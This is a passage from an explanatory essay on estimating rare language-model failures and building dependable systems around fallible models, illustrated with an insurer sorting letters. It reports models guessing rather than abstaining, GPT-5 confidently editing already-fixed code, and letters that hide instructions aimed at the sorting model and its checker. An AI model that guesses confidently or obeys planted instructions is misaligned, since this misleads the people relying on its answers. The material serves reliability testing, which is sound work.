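$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer prompts have higher scores. Now let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among $n$ prompts. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so

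$$-\log n = aQ(n) + b, \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper mistakenly prints the solution with $\log n - b$ instead of $\log n + b$. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version.

To fit the line, the tester takes the ten highest scores from a test of $M$ prompts and treats the $i$-th highest as the score that a share $i/(M+1)$ of prompts exceed. Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 letters. The riskiest fails 1% of the time, the tenth riskiest fails 0.1% of the time, and the other eight lie on a straight line between them. Then $a$ is about −5.68 and $b$ about −15.58, which gives these forecasts:

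| Number of letters | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest letter |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |
| 10 million | 40% |

With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 letters would be 99% instead of 13%. Jones and colleagues' reported forecasts are much too accurate to have come from the printed formula, so the error is presumably only in the text.

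The insurer can also use the line in reverse, to estimate how common a given level of risk is. In this example, about one letter in 47 million would fail more than half the time.

The chance of at least one failure across many letters, each answered once, usually matters more. It can be high even if no single letter is risky. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance by drawing failure probabilities from the test results and, for rare prompts beyond those results, from the fitted line.

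Their reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution,

$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $\psi$ is large, and taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. The theory doesn't establish that a language model's scores belong to this type. Jones and colleagues suggest that they might, by analogy with the regular way in which models improve as developers train them for longer, and then check the forecasts against data.

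### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each substance, and the researchers computed the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

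The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of that size rarely amounted to more than a few percentage points.

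Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the method tends to overestimate risk when the line really is straight. The highest score in a test is, on average, rarer than the formula implies, so the fitted line makes risk grow too fast with the number of prompts.

A smaller experiment is closer to what a customer with text-only access could do. The researchers ran 10,000 requests through Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times each and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts for the riskiest request were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but extended only to 10,000 requests. The experiment took at least a million runs per substance. An insurer that ran 1,000 letters 1,000 times each would pay $8,000, excluding output charges. It could save money by stopping early on letters that show no failures, since only the ten riskiest affect the fitted line.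 Importance sampling on each letter would save more, but the version that Angell and colleagues use needs the model's weights.

Mistakes in the answer key are especially damaging here. If clerks have mislabelled 3% of the 1,000 test letters, about 30 letters will seem to fail almost every time, and these will take all ten of the top places. The line would then reflect the clerks' errors rather than the model's. Before fitting the line, somebody has to recheck the labels of the highest-scoring letters, which takes only a few minutes.

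### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

As Schwarzer and Niekum explain, the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test results and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be riskiest. The first assumption fails for many common distributions, including the normal distribution, whose tail bends. An insurer can look for a bend in its own data, but ten points give little evidence.

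It has no such check on the second assumption. Suppose one customer in 20,000 encloses an old cancellation letter with a complaint about how the insurer handled it, and the model usually files these as new cancellations. A random test of 1,000 letters has only a 5% chance of including one, while a year's post contains about 100. If the test includes none, its ten riskiest letters will all be of other kinds, and their scores could fall on a straight line that is still far too low.

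Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen because the error was large, a test of 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts. That extrapolation was only about eightfold, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to 900-fold.

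The difference may be because Jones and colleagues had a single model write all the requests for a substance from the same instructions, which probably made them much more alike than messages from real users. They also assumed that the tested and future prompts come from the same source, which excludes attackers who adapt to what they learn about the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the chance that the model would reveal the password. A customer who rents a model cannot retrain it this way, and even a developer would need a large set of training prompts that includes the rare kinds.

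### Approaching a rare failure in stages

Another way to estimate a rare event is to split it into a chain of commoner ones. If one answer in ten is longer than 1,000 tokens, and one in ten of those is longer than 5,000, then one answer in 100 is longer than 5,000. Engineers have long used this idea, under the name of subset simulation, to estimate how often structures and machines fail, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. Let $A_1$ to $A_m$ be increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, with $A_m$ the failure itself. Then

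$$P(A_m) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_m \mid A_{m-1})$$

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to prompts with a method called RareTrap. It needs only the text of the model's answers and a number that says how bad each one is, such as its length. In the standard version, the software follows these steps:

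1. It generates 1,000 random prompts, sends them to the model and scores the answers.
2. It keeps the prompts with the worst 10% of answers and takes the mildest score among them as a threshold.
3. It makes random changes to the kept prompts and sends the new versions to the model. If a new answer is at or beyond the threshold, the new prompt joins the sample. If not, the previous prompt counts again. This continues until the sample is back to 1,000.
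4. It repeats the second and third steps with stricter thresholds until at least 10% of the sample reaches the target.

Each completed level contributes a factor of 0.1. If there are $m-1$ completed levels, and $n_F$ of the $N$ prompts in the last sample reach the target, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times \frac{n_F}{N}$$

A smaller run might use 200 prompts in each sample. If 40 of the 200 prompts reach the target after three completed levels, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 40/200 = 0.0002$, or 2 in 10,000. The first sample takes 200 runs of the model and each level adds 180, for 740 in total. A tester who ran 740 ordinary random prompts instead would most likely see no failures.

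The estimate is fairly rough. If all the prompts in each sample were independent, its standard error would be about 39% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 32,000 prompts to match that precision. The true error is larger because many of the prompts are altered copies of one another.

Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often models produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt, which wastes money and can tie up a service. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last sample reached 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimated rate of 3.35 in 10,000 from 3,700 runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning had used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received nothing.

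### Why these figures are not rates in use

Software, rather than users, wrote the prompts in these experiments. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into positions in the embedding space of a small second model, where every token has a location. It then picks the nearest token for each of 40 places in the prompt. A tester can reproduce the resulting strings exactly and alter them slightly, but they are nothing like customers' letters. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

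Changing the second model changes the strings, which changes the result. For one Nvidia model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated chance of an answer of 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own embeddings and 0.93% when they came from those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

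The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts. When the small Qwen model supplied the prompts for all ten open-weight models, the estimates ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But the models might rank differently on letters to an insurer.

In four settings, the researchers also estimated the probability by ordinary sampling, and the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the resulting 95% interval each time. They do not claim the estimates are accurate for much rarer events, which they could not check this way. Tied scores can also distort the estimate. In one extra test, the threshold was 275 tokens at two levels in a row, and the paper reports no probability for that run.

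RareTrap works if prompts that get bad answers lead gradually to prompts that get worse ones. It suits answer length well, because prompts that get 8,000 tokens are a good place to look for prompts that get 20,000. It would miss a failure that has no warning signs. For example, if a secret phrase triggers bad behaviour, a prompt with half the phrase may get a normal answer, so no intermediate threshold would guide the search towards the full phrase. RareTrap can also follow one route to failure and miss another whose early stages look mild.

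The insurer's sorting job has no natural scale because each label is either right or wrong. The insurer could run each letter 100 times and use the share of wrong labels as the score. It would also need a way to alter letters while keeping them as varied as real post, and nobody has a formula for how customers write. Liu and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the prompt fixed and splitting the model's answers into stages, but their result covers only one prompt.

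With access to activations, a tester can apply the same splitting inside the model. Parulekar and Liu did this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), using small models of one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model's first choice would be a particular token, for tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched through prompts often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.

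Their method came close to the true values, while a competing one tended to overestimate. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the competing method could score better. An insurer might well prefer it, since an overestimate leads to some unnecessary checks but an underestimate could leave a customer without cover. However, the splitting method relies on a fitted description of typical activations, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when the activations are unusual in a way the description doesn't capture.

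### Sampling where failures cluster

Kim and colleagues found that the failures of accurate models can be very unevenly spread. They tested three fairly small models on nine templates for school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each template. To reduce the effect of chance, they had each model answer each problem several times and counted a failure only if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

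In one template, the problem is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and the blue fraction can take 31 values. About 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, came from versions in which the fraction was 2/7. The model was therefore well over 100 times as likely to fail on a version with 2/7 as on one with another fraction. In one example, it worked out that there were 84 golf balls and then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

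A tester who knew this in advance could use 2/7 more often and correct for it afterwards. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to find such values. The method starts by drawing every value equally often, then over ten rounds raises the probability of values that appear in failures. The final estimate uses importance sampling to correct for the changed probabilities. For example, if 2/7 comes up in half the draws instead of one in 31, each failure with 2/7 counts as about 0.065 of a failure.

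This method did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, where it needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling for the same precision. For every other pair of model and template, the reduction was less than 20-fold. It was almost zero on a template about popcorn, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out.

The method can distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary test. The table shows failure rates on a template about fish, using a majority vote over 16 answers.

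| Model | Failures per 100,000 problems | 99% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b (low effort) | 25.4 | ±1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.8 | ±1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.4 | ±1.5 |

All three models are more than 99.9% accurate, and each would probably make no mistakes on 1,000 random problems. Yet Qwen's model fails 2.4 times as often as OpenAI's. These rates are for a vote over 16 answers, and a single answer is less reliable. With a vote over four answers, the Qwen model's failure rate rises to 150 per 100,000.

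The "five nines" standard is 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest nonzero failure rate that Kim and colleagues report is 17 in 100,000. For some pairs of model and template, they saw no failures in a million draws and give an upper limit of 0.53 in 100,000, which would meet the standard. But the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they were not independent. For 100,000 independent trials, the same formula gives a limit of 5.3 in 100,000, which is too high to meet the standard.

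The method saves much work only if failures cluster around particular values and the early rounds find some of them. If a failure needs a rare combination of values, the software may never learn to sample that combination more often. Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing at least 10% of the final samples uniformly, so an overlooked failure still turns up at least a tenth as often as in an ordinary test of the same size. However many samples the tester takes, none will include a problem worded differently from the template.

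The rates are also calculated as if every version of a problem were equally common. An insurer whose brokers use standard forms could instead use the actual share of each form and each entry in the letters it receives. It might find that one broker's form causes most of the serious errors and correct its instruction to the model for that form. If the form accounted for 82% of the errors, as 2/7 did for the juggling problem, the failure rate would fall to less than a fifth of what it was, provided the new instruction caused no other errors. The remaining errors would probably be more scattered, so measuring the new rate could take nearly as many letters as ordinary sampling.

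## Building a dependable system around a fallible model

Suppose the insurer's tests show that the model misfiles one letter in 100, ten times the rate the insurer can accept. The insurer can't repair the model, but it can decide which letters the model receives, what happens to the answers and how often to ask again. These measures can make the system more reliable than the model inside it, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

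### Restricting the prompts and the answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a system that never makes up facts is easy to build. It stores the answers to a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator for sums, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The insurer's table for the forty standard letters works in much the same way, but it doesn't cover most letters.

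A looser restriction excludes the kinds of letter on which the model fails most often. Disputed claims make up half the post of the second insurer described earlier, and the model misfiles 1% of them, which brings its overall failure rate to 0.53%. If disputed claims go straight to clerks, the model's failure rate on the remaining letters is 0.052%. The clerks then have to read half the post, and the insurer needs a way to identify disputed claims before they reach the model.

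Suppose customers with a disputed claim are meant to tick a box on a cover sheet, and 5% of them forget. If the model misfiles 1% of these letters too, the rate rises to just under 0.1%, barely inside the limit. But customers who forget the box may also write less clearly. If the model misfiles 5% of their letters, the rate is 0.29%. The insurer should measure the failure rate on letters that have passed the screen, because the old figures come from a different mix of letters.

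Accepting only the 12 labels as answers limits what the system can do on any prompt, because the check is a few lines of ordinary code and doesn't depend on the model. The check doesn't make the label correct, so a customer who hides instructions in a letter may still get it into the wrong queue. But the customer can't make the system pay a claim.

When an answer is nearly in the right form, it may be better for the program to discard it than to repair it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found that when their model gave a badly formatted answer to a step of a puzzle, its reasoning had often gone wrong as well. Discarding those answers instead of repairing them left fewer steps on which the first two answers were both wrong. If the same holds for letters, an answer such as "Cancellation/Complaint" is a warning that the model's reasoning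 may be wrong, and the program should send the letter to a clerk.

### Checking each answer

A checker can inspect every label before the program acts on it. Let the model's failure rate be $p$, and let the checker have sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$. If clerks correct every flagged letter, then

$$\text{failures left} = p(1-s), \qquad \text{letters sent to clerks} = ps + (1-p)f$$

With a failure rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, undetected failures make up 0.1% of letters, which just meets the insurer's target. Clerks read 1.89% of the letters, or about 38,000 a year, which takes 315 hours. False alarms ruined the estimate when the insurer used a judging model to measure a rare failure rate, but here each one takes only 30 seconds of a clerk's time.

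The calculation assumes that the checker catches 90% of this particular model's failures. A checking model that misreads the same phrases will catch fewer, and if it catches only 50%, the remaining failure rate is 0.5%. A letter that contains instructions to the first model can also contain instructions to the checker.

The best checks use information the model didn't have. A program can check whether the policy exists, or whether the address in a "change of address" letter differs from the one on file. For cancellations, the insurer can ask the customer to confirm, since the customer knows what they meant.

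### Letting the system abstain

A system abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. This works only if some signal distinguishes the answers that are likely to be wrong from the rest. Telling the model to abstain may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The disagreement between those dates would have shown that the model was guessing, and a customer with text-only access can measure such disagreement.

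The insurer could run each letter ten times and file it automatically only if enough of the runs give the same label. To decide how many is enough, the tester uses held-out letters, which nobody used in writing the instruction. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Runs that must agree | Letters filed automatically | Misfiled among those |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 of 10 | 99% | 0.80% |
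| 8 of 10 | 97% | 0.40% |
| 10 of 10 | 92% | 0.08% |

The strictest threshold meets the target and leaves 160,000 letters a year for clerks. Running every letter ten times also raises the yearly input charge from $16,000 to $160,000. The tester needs a fresh sample before relying on the 0.08%, because the best of several thresholds may have done well partly by luck. If 3,000 automatically filed letters in the new sample contain no failures, the usual 0.1% bound applies to letters that pass the threshold.

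Conformal prediction is a way of setting the threshold that comes with a guarantee. The insurer first chooses a tolerated error $\alpha$, such as 1%. The tester then follows these steps:

1. Run each of $n$ held-out letters ten times and give it a score, which is 1 minus the share of runs that produced the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $q$. With 999 letters and a tolerated error of 1%, that is the 990th.
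3. For a new letter, score all 12 labels in the same way and keep those with a score of at most $q$.
4. File the letter if exactly one label is left. Otherwise send it to a clerk.

The correct label is among those kept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. If the new letter comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is above the threshold is at most $\alpha$. The program can misfile a letter only when the correct label was not kept, so it misfiles at most 1% of the incoming post.

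The condition is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the held-out letters and the new one must not change the probability of what the tester sees. Random draws from one stable source satisfy it. It fails when a new kind of insurance appears, the model version changes, or a customer writes letters designed to fool the system.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all letters and over the held-out samples the tester might have drawn. If disputed claims make up 5% of letters, the system could lose the correct label for a fifth of them and still stay within 1% overall. The error rate among automatically filed letters can also exceed 1%, because the 1% is a share of all letters, including those that went to clerks.

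Conformal prediction can't make a confidently wrong model useful. Suppose the insurer sets the tolerated error at 0.1%, but the model gives the same wrong label in all ten runs for 0.5% of letters. Those letters have a score of 1, so the threshold becomes 1, every label stays in every prediction set, and every letter goes to a clerk. The guarantee still holds, but the system no longer sorts any post. Clerks' mistakes in the held-out labels have the same effect, because a mislabelled letter looks like a confident error by the model.

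### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

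They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only if $c$ is greater than $t$. A target of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 90% makes it 9.

An insurer can use the same formula to choose its own target. If misfiling a letter costs 99 times as much as filing one automatically saves, the model should be at least 99% likely to be right before the program acts. The insurer must estimate that probability from results on held-out letters. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

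### Repeating and voting

Instead of handing disagreements to a clerk, the system can take the majority answer. If each of three answers is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong about 0.03% of the time, less than a thirtieth of the rate for one answer. Now suppose that half the errors are shared, so that all three answers are wrong together in 0.5% of cases. The independent errors add less than 0.01%, so the majority is wrong about 0.5% of the time. With a hundred answers the rate would still be about 0.5%, because extra votes remove only the independent errors.

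The benefit of voting over repeated runs of one model depends on how the failures are spread over the letters. A failure rate of 1% could mean that the model fails on each letter once in 100 runs, or that it fails every time on one letter in 100. Voting eliminates almost all the failures in the first case and none in the second.

The evidence suggests that many failures are of the second kind. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave GPT-5 and three other models 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each task five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, and 44% of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five fixes failed. If its failures had been unrelated to the task, this would have happened on about three tasks.

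The five failed fixes for a task also resembled one another far more than fixes for different tasks did. That comparison is weak because two attempts at the same bug usually edit the same code. Some of the 19 may not be failures, since OpenAI abandoned this benchmark over tests that could reject working code. But a count of completed runs would have shown GPT-5 succeeding every time, and a consistency check could have been just as misleading.

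Asking the model to be careful didn't help much. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% when Mehta had it state its understanding of the bug before editing, and was 44.0% when it had to write a failing test first. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug beforehand, so the right response was to change nothing. Each of the four models still edited the code in at least 60% of runs.

### When different models make the same mistake

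Using different models makes the errors somewhat less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

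Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error. Such questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger link for forecasts. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Even forecasts that gave the true probabilities would all be too low whenever something unlikely happened, so a high correlation doesn't show that the models share a flaw.

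A better voting rule can't help if no agent has the right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined the errors of a three-agent majority on a question-answering dataset. In 83.1% of those errors, none of the agents had produced the correct answer.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

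The versions were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some of the shared mistakes came from the subject matter. For instance, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot about 180 degrees.

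The data from this experiment show a large benefit from voting, although people often cite it as proof that voting doesn't work. An average version failed on 702 inputs in a million. The published counts of joint failures imply that a majority of three randomly chosen versions would fail on at most 37. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson conclude only that such a system may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

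Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures.

Programs written by coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had agents from five vendors write 69 versions from the same specification in three programming languages. If failures were independent, a million inputs should have produced 6 joint failures for the Pascal versions, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The similar totals suggest that changing the language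 did little to vary the mistakes.

An insurer that wants several models to vote should therefore test them on its own letters and count how often they fail on the same ones. If two models each fail on 1% of the letters, and both fail on the same 0.5%, then half of each model's errors are shared, even if the models come from very different companies.

### Splitting the task into small steps

Errors have more chances to occur in longer tasks. If each of a task's $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^n$. At 99.9% per step, a twenty-step task succeeds 98.0% of the time, but a thousand-step task succeeds only 36.8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that models' falling accuracy on long puzzles fits a gradual build-up of small random errors rather than a collapse of reasoning.

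Small steps also make voting easier, because two correct answers to a small question are likely to match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues took this to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution.

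A fresh call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, handled each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the new position. The software discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. It kept requesting answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the new position to the next call. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

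If the correct answer has probability $q$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it is the first to get $k$ votes ahead is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to the whole puzzle.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Lead required | Chance that every move is correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 3 votes | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 votes | 34% |
| 99% | 4 votes | 98.9% |

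The cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Requiring a lead of three takes at least three answers per move, so the run used more than three million calls, but few moves needed many more than three answers. The researchers estimated the cost of the full run in advance to choose the model, and calculated that the other commercial models would have cost thousands of dollars more. Asking for several moves in each call would have raised the cost exponentially, because whole sequences of moves would have had to match.

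The steps were unusually easy to specify. The prompt gives a strategy with two rules. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step has one correct answer, which a short program could compute, and the position contains everything the model needs. The researchers accept that code would solve the puzzle and say they aimed to test long execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own summary, likewise describes the result as the execution of a known plan.

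Even here, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In the published samples of wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move, but wrote the resulting position in two different ways. The software counted these as separate answers, which split the votes for the illegal move.

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. If the correct answer has a probability of 40%, it reaches a three-vote lead first 23% of the time, and a ten-vote lead first only 1.7% of the time.

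*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a line. With the strategy in the prompt, one call per move and a three-vote lead, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles that take 143 moves, 16% of those that take 168, and none of those that take 195. It handled most moves reliably, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones.

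Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its single-move answers disagreed, and by combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This solved 76% of the 195-move puzzles but used nearly five times as many tokens. The hard moves differed from model to model, so a vote between different models might work better here than the leaderboard results suggest.

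### Steps that are right alone but wrong together

People can also inspect the steps of a system made of small steps. Ought, an AI research organisation, argues for supervising the process a system follows instead of rewarding it for good outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although nobody had seen an identical telescope succeed. For a medical question, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest, and people could judge each step.

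Ought gives two reasons. The outcomes of tasks such as forecasting decades ahead arrive too late to learn from, and a capable system trained to score well on a measure of outcomes may raise the score without doing what people wanted. Ought also concedes that training a whole system for one overall measure almost always gives better results on that measure, and that systems trained this way overtook more structured ones in vision and language.

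The insurer hardly needs the first argument, because a clerk can tell in 30 seconds whether a letter is in the right queue. The argument would matter more if the insurer used a model to estimate claims 20 years from now.

A more basic objection is that each step can be correct given its input while the final result is wrong. In the earlier two-step job, one call summarises a letter and another labels it. Suppose the second call sees only the summary. A customer writes, "Please cancel my direct debit, as I'd rather pay by card." The first call accurately writes "Customer wants to cancel direct debit", and the second reasonably chooses "Cancellation". A person who checks each step separately may approve both, even though the letter goes to the wrong department.

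Models' success rate on a combined task differs markedly from the product of their success rates on its parts. Pushkin and Abbé cite research on this difference, known as the compositionality gap, which larger models have not closed. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about ordinary software, where many faults lie in the connections between components.

The insurer therefore has to test the assembled system on whole letters, even if each step has passed its own tests. It could also give the second call the original letter along with the summary, which restores the missing detail.

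## Whether evidence from outputs alone is enough

The insurer has tested whole letters, audited live post and placed clerks downstream of the model, but it still can't explain why the model files a particular letter where it does. Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in relying on a process they can't explain, as long as they have good grounds for thinking it reliable.

### Relying on a process nobody can explain

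Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss this problem for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who cannot access and check all the steps behind its result. Large simulations involve far too many steps for any human to check. If justification required checking them all, nobody would be justified in believing the results.

Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman compares two espresso machines. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works. (An insurer that tolerates one misfiled letter in 1,000 needs much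 more than a tendency towards truth, so it has to add a number.)

Goldman requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
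- the history of which techniques have worked and which have failed
- expert knowledge

Validation carries over well to language models, as in the insurer's test on 3,000 letters. Verification is hard to apply because nobody has written down the equations that a letter-sorting model is supposed to solve. Robustness analysis is also less informative for language models. In Durán and Formanek's example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing, but one gave an infected share of the population 5–10% larger than the other. The researchers could trace the gap to that simulation's known simplifying assumption that people mix evenly. Nobody has a list of assumptions to check when two language models disagree about a letter, and models that agree may be making the same mistake.

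In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that reliability is more than a track record. One of his examples is a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When its developers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán objects that this gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what people know about crime. This objection applies less to the insurer, because a letter belongs in the cancellations queue if a careful clerk would put it there.

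Medicine offers a practical argument for judging by results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have often been wrong. For years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent it, but developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. If explanations are this unreliable, a hospital that chooses a system it can explain over a more accurate one it can't may be harming its patients.

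This argument covers only tested uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. It also doesn't settle how much a system should do on its own. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides of the medical debate and found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that nobody can explain. The insurer's system isn't fully autonomous, since a clerk reads each cancellation before a policy ends.

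### Which conditions a track record covers

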